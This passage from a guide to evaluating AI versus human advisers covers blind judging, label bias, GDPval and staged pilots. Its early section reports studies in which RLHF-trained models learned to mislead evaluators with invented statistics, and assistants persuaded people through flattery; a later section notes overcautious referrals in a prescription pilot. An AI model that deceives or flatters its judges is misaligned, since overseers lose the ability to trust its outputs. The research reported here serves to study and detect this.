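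Fluency may have raised the ratings of GPT-3's answers. They were about as long as the doctors', at 40 to 47 words on average, and did not differ reliably from them on a standard readability formula. Yet in the blind experiment, participants rated their understanding of the AI answers at about 4.5 out of 5 and of the doctors' answers at 3.97. Some of the doctors had written hurriedly, with misspellings and broken sentences. Shekar and colleagues didn't test whether this lowered the doctors' other ratings, but it would explain why even low-accuracy AI answers were rated about as highly as the doctors'.

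Training can make wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If raters approve of answers that only look right, training rewards the model for producing them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models from 2023. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs and was rewarded during training for passing two easy tests, which stood in for human approval. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

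| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. Before training, they might defend one answer at the start of an argument and the other at the end, which revealed the error. After training, their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics.

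*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems with this training. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the model that predicted ratings was never given the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to make its answers sound right but not to make them correct.

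When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model and made other fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately to make the design realistic.

The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading. It is better evidence about human judges, because the evaluators did have the passages. People who didn't know which version they were judging often believed the invented evidence, regardless of how the models had learned to invent it.

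Public rankings of AI models have had to deal with similar biases. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In August 2024, the site's operators introduced a correction for style, which works roughly like this:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + style weight × (style of A − style of B)

Style here means length and formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. The weight, estimated from the votes, measures how much voters favour these features, so that the strengths reflect whatever else voters liked. The correction can only cover features that a program can count, so it misses flattery and invented evidence. It may also penalise an answer that is longer because it contains more useful detail.

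More recent work suggests that people struggle to judge an adviser even after talking to it several times. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. Participants knew that it was an AI, so the test was not blind, but in some experiments they could judge its accuracy only from the conversation.

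In those experiments, assistants that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded people in the last one 48% of the time, compared with 38% for assistants that had always been right. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the rates were 21% for the assistants that had always been wrong and 67% for those that had always been right. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and it would work just as well on someone who didn't know the flatterer was an AI.

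### What a judge loses by not knowing the source

Besides being evidence of accuracy, an answer's source helps a judge decide where to look for errors. Suppose a judge has 100 answers, half from people who never invent references and half from an AI model that invents one reference in every ten answers. The judge has time to look up the references in 50 answers. A judge who knows the sources can check all the AI answers and find all five invented references. A blinded judge has to choose answers at random and will find half of them on average.

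Losing this information matters only if judges would use it, and the lay participants in these studies seem not to have. The AI label didn't help them find fallacies or make them less willing to follow weak medical advice. The loss could matter more for experts who know how a particular system tends to fail, which might explain the physicians' harsher grades. In the example, the judge could find every invention without knowing the source by looking up the references in all 100 answers, but that would take twice as long.

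### Experts, checklists and ground truth

Expert judges are clearly better than lay ones, but they are far from perfect. The experts who checked the collection of comments that Nahar and colleagues used often disagreed about which ones contained fallacies. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators were students with Python experience who could run the code, yet their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model's training. They spent slightly more time on the programs written after training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the rise.

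Rating each quality separately can stop a good one from hiding a fault. Shekar and colleagues' physicians graded accuracy and completeness separately, so they could mark an answer as correct but missing something important. AI answers still got lower grades on both when the physicians knew the source. In Nahar and colleagues' study, trust in the commenter and overall opinion of the commenter correlated at 0.89, so asking separate questions doesn't guarantee independent judgments. Wen and colleagues asked only whether an output was correct, so their study doesn't show whether more detailed ratings would have protected their evaluators.

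Judges can also work out their own answer first. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this on ten AI models that grade answers. Answering the question first raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% compared with judging answers and explanations as usual, and an instruction to judge conservatively raised it by 25%. Acceptance of right answers also rose by 11–12%, but compared with judging answers without explanations. Because the baselines differ, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better telling right answers from wrong ones and how much from a stricter standard for accepting any answer. The effects also varied between models, and people might respond differently.

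Checking answers against ground truth avoids most of these problems. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had about 34. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. Jones and colleagues' participants became more sceptical of a bad adviser once they could see the correct answers, and they needed no special expertise to do so.

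Checking whether advice is correct is often expensive or slow, and expert opinion is an imperfect substitute. For example, a panel of blinded mechanics could read a description of a car and say whether a chatbot's advice about an amber warning light sounds right, but someone would have to inspect the engine to find out whether it is.

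## How is a source-blind evaluation designed and run?

In a source-blind evaluation, judges assess answers without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Suppose a city council's policy staff answer questions from councillors, such as how many households would qualify for a proposed tax discount. The council is considering an AI system for the same work. The council takes 60 past questions, collects one answer to each from its staff and one from the AI system, and has judges assess all 120 unlabelled answers.

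### Auditions and peer review

Blind judging is much older than AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American orchestras began putting a screen between the jury and auditioning musicians. Some also laid carpet so that footsteps wouldn't reveal a candidate's sex. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, studied audition records from eight orchestras and estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%. That figure became a standard argument for hiding identities.

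The evidence that screens helped women in orchestra auditions is weak. Overall, women did worse relative to men in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse argued that screens had encouraged less accomplished women to apply, so they compared how the same musicians fared with and without a screen. This left few cases and large margins of error, and in semi-final rounds the screen seemed to hurt women. In 2019, the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that such noisy results couldn't support the headline claim. The orchestras also chose when to use screens, so other changes may have affected the results.

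A computer science conference avoided that last problem by randomising (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017, *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*). Each of 500 submissions went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies.

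*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that the statistical test behind these figures can find bias where there is none. The test used blind reviewers' scores to adjust for each paper's quality, but a couple of scores measure quality imprecisely. If famous authors write better papers, part of their advantage remains after the adjustment and looks like favouritism. Reviewers who could see authors' names had also used them when bidding for papers to review. The council should therefore assign answers to judges at random and directly compare labelled and unlabelled judgments of the same answers.

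### Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

The council should draw the 60 questions at random from its records, because staff who pick them by hand may favour questions that suit one side. It can first sort the records by type and draw from each type, so that rare but important kinds of question appear in the sample.

Past questions are useful because the council may now know the truth, such as how many households claimed the discount. The AI system might know it too, so the council should give the system only the documents that staff had at the time, turn off web search, and prefer questions more recent than the system's training data.

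The human answers must be a fair comparison. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks along with their own finished work, which typically took them several hours. If the council's staff rushed their answers between meetings, the AI system would be judged against a weaker standard, and the council could ask staff to answer again with a fixed amount of time.

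The AI system should get the instructions it would get in real use. When OpenAI shortened its instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Testing with a carefully written brief may therefore overstate how well a system will handle one-line emails from councillors.

The council should also fix the model and its settings beforehand and use the first answer the model gives, because the council wants to know what its staff would normally receive. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, ran their paper-writing system several times on each idea and submitted the best result, which suited their aim of finding out whether the system could produce even one paper that would pass peer review.

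### Removing signs of origin

Removing the author's name is rarely enough to hide the source of a piece of work. In GDPval, OpenAI removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style or content. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may still have recognised the source of some of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

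The council can ask staff and the AI system to write answers of the same length. It can then put every answer into the same template, with the same font and heading style, and delete greetings, signatures and remarks such as "as we told the committee in March". An editor who won't be judging should make these changes, and a second person should compare each edited answer with the original to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

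Figures, references, caveats and expressions of doubt should stay, because they are part of the advice. Having an AI model rewrite all 120 answers in one style would be quicker, but the model might correct errors or introduce new ones without anyone noticing.

### Planting errors

The council needs to know which answers are wrong to learn whether judges notice mistakes, and not just which answers they like. Specialists should check all 120 answers against the records before the judging starts. The council can then plant one serious error in each of 15 staff answers and 15 AI answers, chosen at random. Some errors should be visible in the text, such as a total that doesn't match its parts, while others should require checking another document, such as a misquoted eligibility rule.

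Both sets need the same number and kinds of errors. If only the AI answers contained them, a judge who disliked AI and could recognise its style would appear good at finding mistakes. Judges should know that some answers may contain planted errors, but not how many. The council must destroy the altered copies afterwards so that nobody acts on them.

The AI Scientist-v2 experiment shows how much reviewers can miss. Workshop reviewers scored one of the system's papers high enough for acceptance. Yamada and colleagues later examined the paper's code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. They also found that one of the paper's charts contradicted its text. Neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues published mentions these faults.

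Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that staff and AI systems really make. The specialists' check also supplies some real errors, and the council should report how often judges caught each kind.

### Criteria, order and judges

The council should write its criteria before anyone reads the answers. The main question could be whether the judge would act on the answer as it stands, yes or no. Judges can then list any errors and score accuracy, completeness and clarity separately. The council should also decide in advance what result would justify a pilot, or it will be tempted to pick the measure on which its preferred side did best.

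GDPval shows why separate scores matter. Its graders gave an overall preference, which could depend on layout and style as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and was especially good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly. A council that mainly needs the right figures might reasonably choose GPT-5.

Twelve judges read 30 answers each, giving 360 judgments in total and three per answer. At 20 minutes per judgment, this takes 120 hours. Each judge should see the answers in a different random order and never see both answers to the same question. The judges should come from outside the policy team, perhaps from a neighbouring council, because colleagues may remember an answer or recognise its author.

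Several judges are necessary because even experts disagree. In GDPval, two graders of the same work agreed only 71% of the time, on a scale that gives half credit when one of them calls a tie, compared with about half the time for two people tossing coins. If each of the council's judges is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 84% of the time. The gain will be smaller if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

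### Testing whether the blinding held

Once judges have submitted all their ratings, the council can show them the answers again and ask who wrote each one. Asking earlier would make them think about authorship while they judge. Clinical trials use a simple score for this kind of test:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses, including "don't know"

Random guessing would produce an index of 0, and an index of 1 means that everyone identified the source. Suppose that in the 180 judgments of AI answers, judges guess correctly 99 times, guess wrongly 54 times and say "don't know" 27 times. The index is 0.25, as if judges had recognised a quarter of the answers and guessed at random on the rest. The council should calculate the index separately for staff answers, since judges who guess "AI" every time would score 1 on the AI answers and −1 on the staff answers.

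A wrong guess about an answer's source can also affect its rating. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, describes a 2024 student contest in which three judges read 41 stories by people, AI or both without knowing how each was made. All three felt certain that one oddly phrased story relied heavily on AI, but its author had used none. Park concludes that telling human from machine writing is virtually impossible, but one contest with only four stories written entirely by AI is limited evidence for such a broad claim. Still, the example shows that a judge who dislikes AI could mark down a human answer because it seems artificial.

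The council should therefore also compare ratings of answers that judges attributed to AI with ratings of those they attributed to staff. A gap wouldn't prove bias, because judges may have guessed "AI" when an answer was poor. Asking judges why they guessed as they did helps separate the two explanations. Discarding all the judgments with correct guesses would be a mistake, because it could remove the worst AI answers and make the system look better than it is.

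### Separating quality from error detection

The council should use only the unaltered answers to compare the quality of the two sources. The planted errors are for measuring how well the judges tell sound answers from flawed ones. The table gives invented results for the council, assuming for simplicity that all the unaltered answers were sound.

| | Staff answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers accepted | 99 of 135 (73%) | 115 of 135 (85%) |
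| Flawed answers accepted | 15 of 45 (33%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| All answers accepted | 114 of 180 (63%) | 142 of 180 (79%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.05 | 0.79 |

Judges rated the AI answers higher on average but also accepted nearly twice as many of the errors in them, which the average rating alone would not have shown. Perhaps the AI system's fluent writing made its mistakes harder to notice.

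If judges miss 60% of AI errors but only 33% of staff errors, the safer source depends on how often each is wrong in ordinary work. If the specialists had found serious errors in 15% of staff answers and 5% of AI answers, about 5% of staff answers would be wrong and get past a judge (15% × 33%), compared with 3% of AI answers (5% × 60%), so the AI system would still be safer. If both were wrong equally often, the AI system would be more dangerous.

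Sixty questions can detect only large differences of this kind. The 27-percentage-point gap in accepted errors would have a margin of about 20 points either way if all 90 judgments were independent. Because three judges read each answer, the judgments aren't independent, and the true margin is wider. A council that cares mostly about missed errors should plant more errors.

### Crossing the true source with the stated source

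The blind test shows how judges respond to the content, but in real use people will usually know the source. To measure how knowing the source affects ratings, the council can give another group of judges the same answers with source labels, half of them false, so that every answer appears under both labels. The table shows invented average ratings out of 5.

| | Labelled "staff" | Labelled "AI" |
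|---|---|---|
| Written by staff | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Written by AI | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Three comparisons are useful:

- **Content effect.** The AI answers average 3.90 across the two labels and the staff answers 3.75, so the AI system's content is worth 0.15 points more.
- **Label effect.** Answers labelled "AI" average 3.65 and those labelled "staff" average 4.00, so the AI label costs 0.35 points.
- **Interaction.** The AI label costs AI answers 0.4 points and staff answers 0.3. The difference of 0.1 shows whether the label matters more for one kind of content.

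An ordinary test with accurate labels would compare only the AI answers labelled "AI" (3.7) with the staff answers labelled "staff" (3.9). The gap of −0.2 combines the content effect (+0.15) and the label effect (−0.35). The council would conclude that its staff write better answers, even though judges slightly preferred the AI system's content and marked it down for its label.

If the labelled answers include the planted errors, the council can also see whether the AI label helps judges tell correct advice from incorrect advice or only makes them more reluctant to accept any advice.

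If a study uses false labels, judges should agree beforehand that they may be misled, and they should learn the true sources at the end. Staff should agree to have their work labelled as AI. A council that doesn't want to deceive anyone can run a disclosure experiment instead, comparing the blind group with one that sees only true labels.

### Revealing the source in stages

Permanently hiding the source would deny judges a useful clue about where to look for errors. A method from forensic science lets them use that clue while limiting the bias it brings.

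In an experiment by Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), five fingerprint experts each re-examined a pair of prints that they had declared a match years earlier. The researchers told them the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly identified a suspect. Three now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by the original verdict. The prints hadn't changed, so the information about the case had probably influenced the experts, though five experts are too few to show how common this is.

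Dror and colleagues (2015) later proposed linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners analyse the crime-scene evidence and record their findings before they see the suspect's sample. They can then revise their first analysis within limits, but must document any changes.

The council's judges can work in a similar way:

1. The judge reads an unlabelled answer and records a verdict, ratings and a level of confidence.
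2. The system locks that record and reveals the source.
3. The judge may carry out more checks and change the verdict, but must log the change and give a reason.

The reason should be specific, such as "this system sometimes misquotes eligibility rules, and I found that it did so here", rather than a general distrust of chatbots. Judges have to guess who wrote each answer before the second step, so the council should reveal authorship only after they have finished the whole blind round.

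The planted errors show whether unmasking helped. In the invented results, judges accepted 142 AI answers in the blind round, 27 of them flawed. Suppose they withdraw 20 of those acceptances after learning the source. If they chose at random, about four of the 20 would be flawed. If 12 are flawed, knowing the source helped them find errors, but if only three are, they were probably reacting to the label. The number of changes may understate the label's influence, because people can be reluctant to change a verdict they have just recorded.

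### Results from GDPval and AI Scientist-v2

GDPval's main result comes from experts in each occupation who compared unlabelled work on 220 tasks. In 2025, they judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as or better than the human professional's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* later gave scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was reporting Elo ratings on a related test, GDPval-AA v2. These rank AI systems against one another, so they can't be read as a share of wins over professionals.

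These percentages count ties as wins for the AI system, so a score of 50% does not mean equal quality. If a tenth of comparisons are ties, an AI system that wins and loses equally often will score 55%.

Win rates also show little about how bad the losses are. OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 3% of these losses "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and roughly another quarter "bad". In 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and thought GPT-5's work was better. For the council, one catastrophic answer about who can be evicted might outweigh dozens of slightly better briefings.

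The AI Scientist-v2 test was far smaller. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers, written entirely by their system, to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The workshop received 43 submissions in all. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was high enough for acceptance and placed it roughly in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

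The result shows that the system could produce a paper that passed, but it provides almost no evidence of how the system compared with human authors. Such workshops typically accept 60–80% of submissions. Even if each AI paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, there would be about a 22% chance that at most one of the three got in. In a later account in *Nature*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also stress that the workshop's standard was substantially lower than the main conference's.

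Yamada and colleagues think that AI-generated papers should always be clearly labeled in public, but they leave open whether reviewers should judge the work on its merits before learning its origin. Staged unmasking would allow both labeling and blind review. Reviewers could record their scores blind, then learn that an AI system wrote the paper and decide whether to examine its code before making a final recommendation. In this case, examining the code might have revealed the overlapping data.

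### Using AI models as judges

The council could save most of its 120 hours by having an AI model judge the answers, but AI judges also react to labels. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in 100 pairs of short stories and 100 pairs of explanatory answers. People had written all the stories, but the researchers labelled one in each pair as human-written and the other as AI-written.

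GPT-4o chose the first story in 78% of pairs when it had the human label and in 62% when it had the AI label. Gemini's figures were 83% and 61%. Half of each gap, or 8 and 11 percentage points, is the effect of the labels, calculated as it was earlier for human readers. For explanatory answers, the gaps were only 4 and 6 points. GPT-4o also favored the more recent date. It chose the first explanatory answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950, but only 42% when the dates were reversed. The council should therefore remove dates from its answers or give both answers to a question the same date.

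No label appeared in either model's explanations of its choices. Marioriyad and colleagues asked only for a brief reason, so the omission may not be surprising, but it means an AI judge's explanations won't reveal this bias.

Asking a model about its attitudes is also an unreliable way to detect source bias. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson tested eight models in mid-2024. All eight rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when shown ten predictions from each and asked to bet on one of the two, the models chose the algorithm more often, even though the human was the better predictor in half of the trials. The practical test is to swap the source labels and see whether the model's verdicts change.

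Even when the labels are removed, a model may rate writing like its own more highly. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval, built from GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts, but it did worse on work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Using a judge from a different developer reduces this risk. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare unlabelled GDPval work, balancing which piece came first. The model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, but with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

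The council could use an AI judge to screen a larger set of questions once it has tested the judge on the original 120 answers. If the AI judge misses the same planted errors as the human judges, adding it to the panel will make the results look more certain without making them more accurate.

### When the source must be disclosed

If the council is in the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act limits how long it can hide the source. Most of the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

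A blind evaluation of saved answers doesn't appear to conflict with these rules, since the judges aren't talking to a chatbot and the council isn't publishing anything. It would still be wise to tell judges at the start that AI wrote some of the answers, as the workshop's organisers did. But in real use, people must learn that they are dealing with an AI system by their first interaction with it, so the council can't wait until residents have judged a chatbot's advice to reveal its source.

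The article also requires developers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their systems' outputs, although EU lawmakers gave systems already on the market a few extra months to comply. These marks could reveal the source to a judge who opens the original file, so the council can keep the marked originals in its records and give the judges printed copies.

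## How do shadow runs, pilots and A/B tests show whether to rely on an adviser?

A blind evaluation shows how judges rate saved answers. It doesn't show how an adviser will do on next month's cases, or whether people will use its advice well. Suppose the council's AI system did well in the blind test, and the council now wants to use it for residents' questions about tax discounts, evictions and bin collections. Its contact centre answers about 2,000 of these a month. The council can test the system in stages:

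| Stage | What it estimates | What it misses | What justifies moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Accuracy on the organisation's own work | Recent changes, and how people react to the advice | The system adds something to current practice |
| Shadow run | Accuracy, speed and workload on live cases | How people react to the advice | Accuracy holds up on every important type of case |
| Limited pilot | Whether the process works, and frequent serious failures | Rare failures, and whether results improve | The pilot ends without triggering its stopping rule |
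| A/B test | The difference that the advice makes | Rare failures and slow outcomes | The main outcome improves by a worthwhile amount |
| Monitoring | Whether performance lasts | What would have happened without the AI, unless some cases go without it | Nothing: it continues for as long as the system is in use |

Most published experience comes from medicine, where many products skip the later stages of testing. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that US regulators had authorised. Researchers could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

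### Past cases and the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018, the hospital software company Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

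In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

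Epic's higher accuracy figure came from how it measured accuracy, not from a miscalculation. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter clinical definition and excluded any score that came after a clinician had already acted. An organisation testing a product should therefore ask what the developer counted as a right answer and when the advice arrived.

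The local test also showed that the model added little to what doctors were already doing. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. A fairly accurate adviser can still be of little use if most of the cases it gets right are ones that staff already handle well.

The model's performance at one hospital is a poor guide to its performance at another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

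The second version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But even though every site had tuned the model on its own past patients, the score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. If the first site had used the second's setting, it would have missed many more patients, while the second would have had many more false alarms using the first's.

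Past cases can't show how an adviser will handle anything that has changed since the data were collected. They also tend to be tidier than live ones, because somebody has already gathered the relevant documents and worked out the question.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the AI system advises on live cases, but nobody sees or acts on its advice. The organisation later compares the advice with what turned out to be true.

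Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, show why a shadow run is worth the wait. Their system, built on the small 2025 model GPT-4.1-mini, reads doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The team scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses real events or reports false ones. For current side effects, it scored 0.92 on 263 past notes but 0.72 in a three-month shadow run on 884 new ones. It scored 0.79 for past side effects in the shadow run. The shadow-run scores also cover two related labels, on which the system had previously done at least as well. The team attributes the drop mainly to changes in note templates, patients and doctors' writing habits.

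Medicine still has no formal guidelines for shadow runs, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), though an international group, Project CANAIRI, is drafting some. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 examples published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the outputs against the clinical truth on site.

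That check takes most of the work. The council could log the AI system's answer to every question for a month and have specialists review only the answers that differed from those of staff. This saves time but misses the errors that both made, so the specialists should also check a random sample of the agreements. When the answers differ, they shouldn't assume that staff were right. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI systems that extracted hospital quality data, in which nearly half of the disagreements came from human mistakes.

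If staff wrongly refuse a discount and the resident doesn't appeal, the council's records will show the refusal as correct, and an AI system that would have granted the discount will look wrong. The council has to reinvestigate some refusals to find these mistakes.

A shadow run also helps an organisation choose settings and plan staffing. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that ran chest X-ray software this way and used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents.

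Because the people making the decisions don't see the advice in a shadow run, it can't reveal whether they would rely on it too much or too little. In the MRI experiment that Campagner and colleagues analysed, a shadow run would have measured the adviser's accuracy but wouldn't have shown how rarely the radiologists would listen to it.

### Pilots and stopping rules

In a pilot, people use the advice in real decisions, but only for some cases and under rules the organisation sets beforehand. Utah, for example, began a pilot of AI prescription renewals in January 2026. A system made by Doctronic questions patients and decides whether to recommend a renewal or refer them to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in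 each class of drug before the system may act alone in that class. They review the next 1,000 after the system has made them, according to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Simple arithmetic shows what a clean record at such a gate would prove. If a system fails in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean run of 300 therefore still allows a failure rate of about 1%. In general:

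highest plausible failure rate after n cases without a failure ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 250 prescription renewals with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,250 it could be as high as 0.24%. Both figures are the upper ends of 95% confidence ranges. They apply only to cases like the ones reviewed, so 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets with no failures show little about antidepressants.

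Utah's first results were not clean in that sense. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. The 91% figure alone doesn't show that, out of every 100 requests, the system recommended six or seven renewals for which the doctor wanted more information first and made about nine overcautious referrals.

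These figures measure agreement with doctors, not whether patients came to harm. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

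A stopping rule should specify what will halt the pilot, who can halt it and who checks for errors. The council might have staff check each AI draft before sending it, and pause the pilot at the third serious error in the first 50 drafts. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, this rule has about an 8% chance of pausing the pilot unnecessarily. If 10% do, which is too many, it has an 89% chance of pausing it. At 5%, the chance is slightly less than half, so getting through 50 drafts without a pause is good evidence against an error rate of 10% but weak evidence against 5%.

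Some errors, such as telling a tenant to ignore a court summons, should stop the pilot the first time they occur. The council should list these errors before the pilot starts, because once it is under way, its supporters can find an explanation for any single failure.

### Three arms of an A/B test

Errors may fall during a pilot because the questions were easier that month or because the council had just trained its staff. An A/B test avoids this problem by randomly choosing which cases, people or sites get the AI advice. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the advice.

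A good test compares people working alone, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI. Suppose staff make errors in 10% of answers alone and 8% with the AI. Comparing only these two results would suggest success. But if the AI alone makes errors in 6%, staff are rejecting too many of its good answers. Anna and Ben did this, and both scored lower than someone who followed all the advice. If the AI alone makes errors in 12%, staff and the AI are correcting some of each other's mistakes, and the council should keep staff working with the AI.

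The AI-only arm may need no extra participants. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a 2025 trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which some doctors wrote discharge documents for simulated patients from scratch and others edited AI drafts. The unedited drafts formed the third group. The council can similarly save each draft before staff change it. This measures only the quality of the answers, so to learn how residents react to a chatbot, the council would have to let some of them use one.

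### Randomising cases, people or sites

Randomising by case is the most efficient method. Each member of staff works with the AI on some questions and without it on others, so differences in skill largely cancel out. The danger is contamination of the unassisted cases. Staff may learn a rule from the AI and apply it to a question they are meant to answer alone, or consult a chatbot on their own phones. If a quarter of the unassisted cases get AI help anyway, a true fall in errors from 10% to 8% will look like a fall from 9.5% to 8%.

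Randomising by person prevents staff from carrying lessons from one arm to the other, although colleagues can still talk. It also requires more cases, because 80 answers from one employee tell the council less than one answer each from 80 employees. The usual correction is:

cases needed = cases needed if all were independent × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's cases are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. With 80 cases per person, even a ρ of 0.02 multiplies the required sample size by about 2.6.

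Randomising by site makes sense when the advice changes how a whole office works. The same formula applies, but m is now the number of cases per site, which is much larger, so the number of sites matters more than the number of cases. Comparing one office that has the AI with one that doesn't gives only weak evidence of the AI's effect, since their results may differ for many other reasons.

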